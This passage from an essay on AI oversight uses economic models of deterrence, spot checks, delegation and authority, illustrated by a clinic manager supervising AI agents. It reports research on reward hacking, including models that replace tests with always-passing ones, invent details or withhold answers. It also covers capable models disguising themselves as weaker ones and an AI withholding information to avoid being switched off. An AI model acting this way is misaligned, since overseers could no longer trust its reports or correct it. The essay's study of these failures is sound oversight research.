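By 2026, the evidence on debate had become more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no significant improvement. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and sometimes became less accurate. When judges discussed a case among themselves, there were signs that wrong positions could be more persuasive than right ones, which is a concern because debate relies on the truth being easier to defend.

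Other studies are more favourable to weak AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a judge's verdicts to train a model, which may learn to please the judge instead of finding the right answer. With a weakened judge, the trained model's accuracy held up worst when the judge saw only the model's answer, better when a critic replied, and best when the model could also rebut the critic. With the rebuttal, the model trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also favours debate in subjects where answers can be checked. It notes that comparisons with consultancy can make debate look better than it is, because a consultant who has to defend an answer it doesn't believe is an artificially poor adviser.

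These findings can be compatible. A judge that is too easily swayed to gain much from a single debate might still favour right answers often enough, over thousands of verdicts, to train a model. The clinic manager, however, has only one decision to make this evening. If she has two models argue about whether to connect the program, the experiment with human judges, which is the closest to her situation, suggests that she would judge better than if she listened to only one of them, but her judgment would still be far from reliable.

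### Judging one's own work

If judging were a separate and easier skill, a model that cannot do a job well might still recognize when someone else has done it well. But a model is a biased judge when the work includes its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked language models to evaluate summaries of news articles. The models tended to favour their own summaries over those by other models and by people, and the better a model became at recognizing its own writing, the more it favoured that writing.

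Because of this bias, an overseer should not let an agent decide whether its own draft is better than a person's, though the bias doesn't show that a model is a poor judge of work by others.

She also cannot assume that the draft is good enough because the agent ranks highly among AI models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of model capabilities.

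### Does checking stay expensive when work becomes cheap?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what AI can usefully do. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The first falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The second depends on people:

Cost of verifying = *w* × *t* / *S*

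Here *w* is the cost of an expert's time, *t* is how long the true quality of the work takes to show, and *S* is the expert's experience. Work whose quality shows after a year costs about 52 times as much to verify as work whose quality shows after a week. The expert remains responsible for undetected errors for the whole year, though she doesn't spend 52 times as long inspecting the work.

A more experienced expert can often foresee how the work will turn out, which lowers the cost of verifying it, but she also charges more. If pay rises faster than experience, hiring more experienced experts makes verification more expensive. For example, if an expert with four times the experience charges eight times as much, the cost of verification doubles.

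A firm can safely automate a task if the agents cost less than people and verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. The danger is that firms may also use agents for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because other people bear part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues expect the number of such tasks to grow as AI improves. They recommend liability, the remedy that worked in the credence goods experiment, because firms that are liable for the harm have reason to spend more on checking.

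Formal mathematics supports only part of this argument. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, an AI system wrote 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In this case, the progress that let agents do the work quickly also made it easy to check, because they could write it in a form that a machine can verify.

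Catalini and colleagues list mathematical proof among the tasks that are easy to verify. But in their model, any check that a machine can carry out, such as a software test, counts as part of doing the work. Only what people must still judge counts as verification, so it is partly true by definition that verification depends on scarce human time. The practical question is how much people must still judge. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to judge one statement that experts had already reviewed, while for the classification of finite simple groups they had to judge thousands of lines of definitions.

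The formula also treats slow feedback and difficult inspection as the same thing. The clinic manager might never discover that her research summary misrepresents a study, but a statistician who read the study could find out in an hour. How hard the summary is to verify depends much more on whether she knows whom to ask than on how long she would have to wait for feedback.

Their warning about using AI to check AI also depends on an assumption in their model, a large penalty for checkers that share the agents' blind spots, which they did not measure. Panickssery and colleagues found that models favour their own writing, which suggests that some penalty exists but not how large it is. For a checker like con-leche, the penalty should be close to zero.

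Like Garicano, they worry about how future experts will gain experience. In the model, people learn to judge work by doing it or by practising in simulations, and their experience gradually fades. In the long run, experience (*S*) equals practice per year divided by the share of experience that fades each year. If agents take away half of the practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by half and, if pay stays the same, verification costs twice as much. Running a proof checker doesn't require such practice, but somebody has to learn enough mathematics to read the statement being proved.

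Even firms that hire experts will not have enough expert time to examine everything their agents produce. Catalini and colleagues expect these firms to check only a sample.

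## How far can spot checks make up for weak judgement?

A spot check is a close inspection of a randomly chosen part of the work. Overseers use spot checks to deter bad work, to estimate how common it is and to catch particular faults. Suppose the clinic manager's agent has cleaned 6,000 patient records, and she compares 300 of them with the originals. The agent might take more care if it stood to lose something when she found a mistake. She could also use the 300 records to roughly estimate how many of the 6,000 are wrong. But if a single record now sends a cancer patient's reminder to a stranger, she would probably miss it.

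### Deterrence

The economics of deterrence goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who treated crime as a choice like any other. In his account, people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time in another way. The same reasoning applies to a worker who is tempted to cut corners. If he cares only about his average gain, he will work honestly as long as:

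Inspection rate × detection rate × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

Becker used a single probability of conviction. Splitting it into an inspection rate and a detection rate separates the overseer's effort from her competence.

Suppose a worker gains 1 by cheating and loses 20 if caught. An overseer who notices every fault in the work she inspects needs to inspect 5% of it, because the expected penalty (0.05 × 1 × 20) then equals the gain. If she notices a quarter of the faults, she needs to inspect 20%, and if she notices one in twenty, she needs to inspect everything. If she notices only 4%, the worker expects to lose 0.8 each time he cheats even when she inspects everything, which is less than he gains. The minimum competence is therefore a detection rate equal to the gain divided by the penalty, and inspecting more work cannot make up for a lower rate.

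A larger penalty lowers this minimum. With a penalty of 200, an overseer who inspects everything needs to notice only one fault in 200. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish those few severely, since this saves on police and courts. But nobody can pay more than they own, and Polinsky and Shavell (1984) note in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* that the best fine in a simple model is the offender's entire wealth. Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict.

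The overseer must also decide which reports to inspect. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts in which only one side knows the outcome, such as a loan to a business whose owner alone knows what it earned. The lender can verify the owner's figure, but this is expensive. Under the best fixed rule, the lender verifies only when the owner reports too little to repay in full, since an owner who repays in full has nothing to gain by lying. The paper also shows that checking at random can be better still for both sides. Later research on tax adds that the authorities should reward taxpayers whom an audit shows to be honest.

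By the same logic, the clinic manager should mostly check agents' claims that a job is complete.

Townsend assumes that verification is perfect. Duncan and Nolan (2019), in *Disputes, debt, and equity*, consider audits that can be wrong. When an audit reveals little about the borrower's true income, the best contracts limit penalties and avoid random checks. A poor inspector also punishes good work, which is one reason to be careful with penalties. If she flags 25% of faulty work but also 5% of sound work, cheating raises the worker's chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points per inspection, so she has to inspect 25% of the work instead of 20%. An honest worker then loses 0.25 per job on average. Penalties won't deter anyone if she flags sound work as often as faulty work.

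Even a competent overseer may not carry out the checks she has announced. If the checks deter cheating, they find nothing, so each new one looks like a waste of time. Pollrich's *Mediated audits* (2017) explains that a costly audit may no longer be in the principal's interest by the time it falls due. Other people also can't easily see whether the overseer is keeping to a random schedule or making an effort. The manager could have a computer choose the records and log whether she opened them, but the log would not show whether she paid attention.

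### Estimation

Spot checks can also estimate how common faults are, even if the agent has nothing to lose. If 1% of the records were faulty, 300 randomly chosen records would all be sound only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So if the manager checks 300 and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* clean checks the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/*n*.

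The rule assumes that she notices every fault she looks at. If she notices only 30%, the limit becomes 3/(300 × 0.3), or 3.3%, and she would need 1,000 clean checks to lower it to 1%. The same correction applies when she finds faults. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, gives the example of an auditor who checks 50 items out of 1,000 and finds them overstated by $3,000 in total. He projects an overstatement of $60,000 for all 1,000. If he noticed only 30% of the overstatement in his sample, the true figure would be nearer $200,000.

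The manager therefore has to know her own detection rate. She could ask a colleague to plant 20 mistakes among the records and see how many she finds. If she finds 6, her best estimate is 30%, but with so few planted mistakes the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%. The limit after 300 clean checks would then be between 1.8% and 8.4%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, recommends a different test, in which the organization periodically samples completed work and asks its reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why.

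An average detection rate can also be misleading. A rate of 30% might mean that she has a 30% chance of noticing any given fault, or that she always notices wrong telephone numbers, which make up 30% of the planted faults, and never notices anything else. In the second case, a thousand more clean checks would give her no information about how common the other faults are.

Spot checks are least useful for rare disasters. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions would erase a clinic's bookings. A perfect inspector who checks 300 actions has only a 3% chance of seeing one. She would need 30,000 clean checks to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. An inspector who notices only 30% of such faults would need 100,000. Either would have to start again whenever the supplier replaced the model, since checks on the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

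### Catching a single fault

The chance that a spot check catches a particular fault is the inspection rate times the detection rate. An overseer who inspects 20% of the work and notices a quarter of the faults in what she inspects has a 5% chance of catching any given fault. These checks can still deter cheating if the penalty is 20 times the gain from cheating.

| Detection rate | Share of work to inspect for deterrence (gain 1, penalty 20) | Limit on fault rate after 300 clean checks | Chance of catching a given fault (20% inspected) |
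|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 4% | Not possible | 25% | 0.8% |

The overseer is more likely to catch a fault that occurs many times. If the agent makes the same mistake in 40 records and she has a 5% chance of catching each one, she has an 87% chance of catching at least one, and can then look for the rest. This assumes that she misses faults through inattention. If she doesn't know that one clinic writes the month before the day, she will miss the mistake in all 40.

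Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could do great harm on its own. The manager would likewise review every change to the live booking system that she cannot undo, and sample the routine work. But an auditor can examine every item and still fail, which the standard calls nonsampling risk. For example, the auditor may choose the wrong procedure, or read a document and not recognize a misstatement in it.

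### What checks do to the work that nobody checks

An effective check can still make the work worse overall. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests do not measure. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces of lower quality and neglect the machines.

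In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides his attention among several tasks and will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Suppose a builder will put ten hours into a job without one, and the owner can measure whether he keeps to the schedule but not how careful he is. Suppose also that the job's value is the hours he spends on care multiplied by the hours he spends on the schedule. On a fixed wage, he splits his time as the owner asks, five hours on each, and the job is worth 25. If the owner offers a bonus for finishing on time, he might work twelve hours, all on the schedule, and the job is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when a job is worth nothing without an unmeasured task, a fixed wage is best, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

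Spot checks with a penalty have the same effect as the bonus, because they reward only what the overseer can check. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another, with weak ones. The clinic manager could give record-cleaning and the research summary to different agents. But if both agents are copies of one model, any incentive that acts through training would still affect both.

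AI models don't get tired, but training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, which can produce the same distortion. Wang and Huang (2026) therefore apply the multitask model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple demonstration. A small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules, but the program that marked its answers read only the last two digits. Each question included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. During training, the model's marks rose while the share of fully correct answers fell.

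*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that the distortion depended on what the marker rewarded. The researchers trained small models against two reward models, programs that score answers. Neither could verify facts, but one gave high scores to confident detail and the other to signs of diligence. Models trained against the first invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97 to 100% of tests. Models trained against the second left 67 to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

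A worker or model may also have several ways to cheat. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes each strategy by its reward and its chance of detection, and assumes that larger rewards carry more risk. Suppose an overseer inspects 20% of the work, with a penalty of 20 for cheating she detects. A crude shortcut that gains 1 is not worthwhile if she notices it in 25% of the cases she inspects. A subtler one that gains 0.6 is still worthwhile if she notices it in 5% of them, because the expected penalty is only 0.2. She may therefore catch planted mistakes much more often than the shortcuts an agent would choose.

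### What is a penalty to an AI model?

An AI agent has no wages or career to lose, so a fine does not deter it in the ordinary sense. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, observe that developers usually create disincentives by updating a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The clinic manager cannot do this. She can use spot checks to estimate how often her agents fail and to catch some of their mistakes, but the checks deter mistakes only if the supplier uses her findings in training or loses money when she complains.

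Wang and colleagues tested whether correction in training works as Becker's theory predicts. They randomly replaced some of a model's scores with scores from a more reliable scorer, and fined the model if its original score had been much too generous. They varied the inspection rate and the fine but kept their product constant, so a risk-neutral offender would respond the same way to every version. Other AI models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training.

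| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | Trained model's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to unstable training, because a rare large penalty makes a few answers dominate an update. A model in this kind of training also learns only from the penalties it receives, so it can't learn to avoid a severe penalty by reading about it, as a person can.

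*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of a fine can also have a ceiling. In the training method it studies, a model writes several answers to the same question, and the method pushes it towards answers that score above the group's average and away from those below. The size of the push is the answer's distance from the average divided by the spread of the scores. A huge fine increases both the distance and the spread, so the push against a caught cheat can never exceed (*K* − 1)/√*K*, where *K* is the number of answers. With 16 answers, the limit is 3.75. At that limit, the other 15 answers, including any cheats that the audit missed, each get a push of about 0.25 in their favour.

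The penalty for cheating still has to be large enough. In one of their experiments, models wrote programs, and some replaced the test with one that always passed. A passing program scored 3.5 and a failing one 0.5. If every passing program in a group cheated, lowering their scores to 0.5 makes all the scores equal, and the model learns nothing from the group. Lowering them to −2.5 puts them below honest failures, so training discourages cheating.

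The choice of what to audit also mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues gave priority to questions on which few answers had passed, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps. When they audited groups of answers in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, 36 to 52% of answers were still cheats late in training. Wang and colleagues, however, found random audits about as effective per audit as targeted ones. The two results need not conflict, because Li and colleagues targeted groups in which an undetected cheat would receive the strongest reinforcement, while Wang and colleagues targeted answers on which two reward models disagreed. Wang and colleagues' model may also have learned to stay just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit, but the evidence is slight and the effect could be due to chance.

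Correction in training can therefore serve as a penalty, but both teams relied on a checker that was much better than the one being fooled. Training on checks can also make the estimates drawn from them unreliable, since a model may learn to satisfy the check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises keeping safety monitors' scores out of training for this reason. A developer that wants both deterrence and reliable estimates could train on some checks and keep others out of training.

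### Is the overseer short of ability or of time?

The detection rate, which we have so far treated as a fixed property of the overseer, also depends on how long she looks. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that people could understand most of an AI's actions if they spent enough time on each. But there are too many actions, so an overseer has to limit the time she spends on each, and the main purpose of scalable oversight is to get better judgement from the same amount of human time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive enough to defeat the purpose of using agents.

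When time is short, checking a sample thoroughly can be better than glancing at everything. In this invented example, an overseer has 100 hours to review 1,000 actions, and her detection rate rises with the time she spends on each one.

| Time per action | Actions reviewed | Detection rate | Share of all faults she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 hours | 50 | 60% | 3% |
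| 5 hours | 20 | 90% | 1.8% |

Spending two hours on each action is best here for both deterrence and estimation. If the penalty is 20 times the gain, spending six minutes per action also leaves her below the minimum detection rate of 5%. Her ability is the same in both cases, so some of what looks like incompetence in an overseer may be haste. This could also apply to training, where the post suggests that developers of more capable models might do better with far fewer judgements, each using far more resources.

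The post concedes that some actions could be so subtle that reviewing one would take more than an AI project's entire budget, though its author considers this unlikely for early models that are not much smarter than people. Spot checks can also miss simple omissions. According to the PCAOB standard, an auditor who samples recorded items will never find items that were left out of the records, however many he samples. The manager could check every study in her research summary and still not discover that the agent had ignored the ten most important ones.

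The manager can find this fault by changing her procedure, without a larger budget. The standard tells auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items. She could pick 20 relevant studies from a medical database and see how many appear in the summary. This takes no statistics, but it has to occur to her that something might be missing.

Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a capable model behaves exactly like a weaker one, nobody who sees only its behaviour can tell the two apart. The model needs to match the weaker one only on the distinctions its evaluator can make, and harder tests of the same kind do not help the evaluator make new ones. If the manager's agents are only making honest mistakes, however, a statistician with enough time could probably find most of the mistakes in the prediction program. The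 quantitative view therefore seems right for the manager, as long as her budget includes the statistician's time as well as her own.

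## When should a less informed overseer let the agents decide?

The clinic manager may have to answer the orchestrator's request before she can find a statistician. If she cannot tell whether the prediction program works, she could let the agents decide, ask for their advice and decide herself, or ignore them and go by what she already knows. Economists have compared these options when the agents know more than the overseer but want something slightly different.

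### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, a company's top executives have the right to reject a division's projects, but they often approve whatever the division proposes.

In their model, an agent looks for a good project and proposes it to a principal, who can always refuse. If she has found out what the projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best. If she hasn't, she can't tell them apart, and she doesn't pick one herself because some would be disastrous. If their interests are close enough that she expects to gain from the agent's proposal, she approves it, and the agent then has real authority.

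Suppose 80% of the agents' proposals would each gain the clinics $10,000 and the rest would each lose them $20,000. The average proposal is worth 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000. A manager who cannot tell the good ones from the bad does best to approve them all. If the average were negative, she should refuse them all. The Claude Code users who approve nearly every permission request may therefore not be careless, since someone who cannot evaluate the requests may have no better policy.

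According to Aghion and Tirole, principals approve more proposals unexamined when they have many subordinates or when a decision is urgent. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) adds that an AI system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if a manager approves every decision. For example, if the orchestrator offers to connect the program either tonight or in a month, the manager may not think of trying it at one clinic first.

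But the right to refuse still has some value to an overseer who knows nothing about the projects. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can withhold approval until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that its project isn't harmful. The manager could refuse to connect the program until the orchestrator shows her, on a copy of the booking system, that a receptionist can switch the program off and restore the previous day's bookings. She can follow this demonstration without understanding the program, though it won't show whether the program picks the right patients.

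### When supervision weakens initiative

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent has to work to find a good project, and has less reason to do so if the principal may overrule the result. More supervision can therefore leave the principal worse off.

Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth $100,000 to her, and the agent's favourite is worth $90,000 to her on average. If she never looks into the projects, the agent works hard enough to find its favourite 80% of the time, and she expects 0.8 × 90,000 = $72,000. Suppose instead that she finds her own favourite 20% of the time and then overrules the agent. The agent now has a say only 80% of the time, so it has less reason to work. If its chance of success falls in proportion, to 64%, she expects 0.2 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 0.64 × 90,000, or about $66,000. She would have to find her favourite about 61% of the time before she was better off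 than if she never looked.

This happens only when the overseer and the agent want nearly the same thing. If the agent's favourite were worth just $50,000 to the overseer, finding her own favourite 20% of the time would raise her expected gain from $40,000 to $45,600.

Spot checks, by contrast, should make a worker more careful. Aghion and Tirole explain that in models of monitoring, both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as cheating on taxes. In their own model, nobody knows which project is best until somebody has looked. By this reasoning, checking whether the testing agent ran its tests should not discourage it, but regularly replacing its choice of tests might.

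Expecting to be overruled probably doesn't make today's AI agents try less hard, since their effort depends mostly on their training and on how much computing time they get. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply the model to more strategic systems that might come later. They suggest that such a system's behaviour would depend on what it believed its overseer knew, and that it might withhold the information she needed to decide whether to switch it off.

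For now, people may be more likely than AI agents to lose initiative. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes a model in which a firm may refuse to delegate decisions to an AI system, even when the system decides better than the firm's staff, because delegating would lead the staff to put less effort into their own judgement.

### Asking for advice or delegating

The overseer can ask an agent that already knows the answer, but *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an adviser whose interests differ from the overseer's will give only a vague answer. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through the standard example, which we can apply to the clinics.

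The manager has to set next year's budget for phoning patients. The best budget is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100,000, and only the agent knows what it is. The supplier charges for each call, so the agent prefers to spend $10,000 more than the best budget. On a scale where $100,000 is 1, the agent's bias, *b*, is 0.1. The loss from a wrong budget is the square of its distance from the best one.

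If she delegates, the budget is always 0.1 too high, which gives a loss of *b*² = 0.010. If she decides without the agent's information, she chooses 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

Suppose she asks for advice and believes whatever figure the agent gives. The agent will name a budget $10,000 above the best one. If she expects this and subtracts $10,000, it will add another $10,000, and this repeats until she can't learn the best budget from an exact figure. But the agent can still credibly tell her whether the best budget is above or below $30,000. She then chooses the middle of that range, which is $15,000 if the answer is below and $65,000 if it is above. If the best budget is exactly $30,000, the agent would like $40,000, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. The average loss from following this advice is 0.031.

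In general, the agent can distinguish *n* ranges, where *n* is the largest whole number for which 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The average cost of deciding on its advice is then:

1/(12*n*²) + *b*²(*n*² − 1)/3

Here the overseer loses three times as much by asking for advice as by delegating, even though she makes the best possible use of what she hears. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course that someone who asks for advice cannot commit in advance to how she will use it. Delegation is such a commitment, so the agent has no reason to hide what it knows.

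Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that this result is fairly general. An overseer should delegate to a better informed agent unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her own uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The veto finding is uncomfortable for AI oversight, which often consists of a person approving or rejecting an agent's proposals.

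The overseer can improve on full delegation by setting a spending limit. In the example, the best limit is $90,000. The agent then spends $90,000 whenever the best budget is above $80,000, which is the right amount on average in those cases. This limit reduces the loss to 0.0087.

The overseer can also announce a short list of options and choose from it after hearing the agent's advice. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) shows that such a list improves the advice and can leave the overseer better off than delegating. If the agent's bias is 0.2 and the overseer commits to choosing either $29,000 or $71,000, her average loss is 0.039, compared with 0.040 if she delegates and 0.061 if she takes advice without committing to a list.

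### How much the overseer needs to know

Delegating is better than deciding with no information until *b*² reaches 1/12, when *b* is about 0.29. An overseer who knows something about the answer should stop delegating at a smaller *b*. If the manager knows from experience whether the best budget is above or below $50,000, she can choose the middle of the correct half, which reduces the average loss from 1/12 to 1/48, or about 0.021. She should then keep the decision once *b* exceeds about 0.14.

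| Agent's bias (*b*) | Agent decides | Agent decides up to a limit | Overseer decides after advice | Overseer decides blind | Overseer knows which half and decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.021 |

More generally, if the overseer can narrow the answer to a range of width *w*, her typical error is 0.29*w*, and she gains by overruling the agent only when that error is smaller than the agent's bias. So the further the agent's goals diverge from hers, the less competence she needs. With a bias of 0.1, she should overrule the agent only if she can place the best budget within a range of about $35,000. With a bias of 0.02, she has to narrow the range to about $7,000.

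An overseer with partial knowledge can often do better by setting a limit than by overruling the agent. Suppose she knows that the best budget is below $50,000, and the agent's bias is 0.2. Her loss is 0.021 if she chooses $25,000 herself, but 0.019 if she lets the agent spend up to $30,000. Overruling the agent is worse than setting the best limit if the bias is below 0.25, at which point the two are equally good.

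So far the agent has known the exact answer, which is unrealistic. Ottaviani also considers an agent whose information is correct with probability *t* and random otherwise. If the agent takes this chance of error into account, the expected loss from delegating is (1 − *t*²)/12 + *b*². For an agent with a bias of 0.1 that is right 80% of the time, the loss is 0.030 + 0.010 = 0.040, so the manager who knows only which half the answer lies in should decide herself. An overseer should therefore compare the expected loss from her own errors with the combined loss from the agent's bias and honest mistakes.

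### If the overseer does not know the bias

These results assume that the overseer knows how the agent's aims differ from hers. If she is unsure of the size of the bias, her expected loss from delegating is the average of *b*², which depends heavily on the worst cases. Suppose the bias has a 95% chance of being 0.05 and a 5% chance of being 0.5. The average bias is about 0.07, and squaring it gives a loss of about 0.005, but the expected loss is about 0.015.

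If the overseer doesn't know the direction of the agent's bias, advice can be better than delegation. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want 0.1 too much or 0.1 too little. She can't tell which way to correct its figure, so she mostly accepts it, and the agent has no correction to offset. Ottaviani shows that her loss is then 0.0087 with advice and 0.010 with full delegation.

People also communicate better than the theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes an experiment in which a manager chose between three projects and only the worker knew which was best. The two had the same interests in three situations and opposed interests in a fourth. In theory, a manager who delegates should give the worker a free choice if the chance of conflict is below 30%, exclude one project if it is between 30 and 48%, and allow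 only one project if it is higher. Managers tightened their limits as conflict became more likely, but whatever the chance of conflict, they often kept the decision and asked for advice. Workers usually told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests conflicted.

The case for delegating to an AI agent depends on the agent slanting its advice in anticipation of the overseer's corrections. If the manager's agent always recommends $10,000 too much but does not anticipate her correction, she can subtract $10,000 and get the right budget.

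The danger may be greater for other users of the same model, because a commercial AI model advises a very mixed group of clients. Ottaviani considers an adviser that cannot tell sophisticated clients from naive ones, who follow its advice literally. If half are naive, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 exaggerates by 0.2. Sophisticated clients correct for this and lose nothing, but naive ones lose 0.04 each, four times as much as they would if all clients were naive.

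### If a mistake could be disastrous or permanent

In the budget example, the loss from delegation never exceeds *b*², because the agent always stays close to the best budget. Aghion and Tirole mention that a principal may reject full delegation because the agent could sometimes impose very bad decisions on her. At a bias of 0.1, delegation reduces the average loss by 0.073 per decision compared with deciding blind. If one delegated decision in 10,000 led to a disaster, this benefit would disappear once the loss from the disaster exceeded about 8,800 times the average loss from a blind decision. An agent that could erase a clinic's bookings might cause a loss that large, but one that only sets a phone budget would not. If the manager can list the disastrous actions in advance, she can prohibit them and delegate the rest.

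Greater uncertainty alone does not always change which arrangement is better. In a related model, *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe* finds that spreading out all outcomes proportionally never causes a switch from communication to delegation. The likelihood of extreme cases relative to ordinary ones could still matter.

The comparison also treats each decision separately, so an overseer who has trusted the wrong agent can take back the next decision. Suppose the manager has 100 decisions to make and the agent's bias is either 0.1 or 0.4. Compared with deciding blind, delegation saves 0.073 per decision if the bias is 0.1 and loses 0.077 if it is 0.4. If she can never take the authority back, she should delegate only if the chance of the larger bias is below 49%. The threshold rises to 97% if she can discover the bias after three decisions and then take over. But this requires her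 to judge the results of those three decisions, and the clinics may not know for months whether the program works.

Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement in which the agent starts work without approval and the principal can stop the work later at a cost. She does so only if the harm is greater than that cost, so the agent keeps much of its initiative. This suits work that she can undo, but it doesn't help once a reminder has gone to the wrong patient.

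An overseer can also give the agents partial authority over a decision. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, takes a weighted average of an AI system's recommendation and one from an independently validated method, and adjusts the weights as evidence about the system accumulates. If the two have equal weight, and the system recommends a budget of $40,000 and the validated method recommends $20,000, the organization spends $30,000. Dixon treats the system's stated confidence separately from evidence of its reliability, which is sensible when agents are overconfident.

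In Dixon's simulations, this policy did best when the AI system was fragile, improving or good. When the system was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly towards the reference method did better. Both approaches need a reference method that somebody maintains. Averaging cannot help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to connect the program.

### Should authority follow capability?

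In the economic models, decisions go to whoever will produce the best results. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, argues instead that "Authority does not follow capability". Decisions about a software project trade off costs, risks and obligations that the project's owners must answer for, so predicting the consequences better than any engineer does not entitle an agent to decide. On this view, humans should keep authority over the same decisions as agents improve, and exercising that authority should become easier.

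This is a claim about who is entitled to decide, so a lower average loss cannot refute it. In the models, however, an overseer who knows nothing gives up 0.073 per decision by keeping the decision when the bias is 0.1. The models also show that formal authority alone may not achieve what Gholinejad wants. A manager who approves every proposal because she cannot evaluate any of them leaves real authority with the agents and keeps only the responsibility.

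Gholinejad proposes that people instead approve a small number of short, stable decisions and contracts (written agreements about how parts of a system must behave), and that machines check every change against them. For example, the manager might decide that the program may never cancel an appointment and that patients without a telephone must get a letter. She can judge these rules as well as anyone, and an automated check could then block any change that breaks them.

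A simple model in the paper illustrates why people can't keep reading every change as the volume grows. Suppose people can review 100 changes a day, about 23% of changes rest on outdated information, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad changes they read. If agents make 100 changes a day, about 5 bad ones get through. If they make 1,000, about 208 get through, because 900 go unreviewed. An automated check that examined all 1,000 and caught 90% of the bad ones would let about 23 through.

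These figures are illustrative, and Gholinejad reports no measured benefit from the proposed system. An automated check also cannot detect that the rule it applies is out of date. The paper examined 452 popular software projects, about half of which had a file of written guidance for coding agents. In the typical file that referred to other files or folders, 9.5% to 22% of those references were broken. A person may need to approve only a few decisions, but someone has to keep those decisions up to date.

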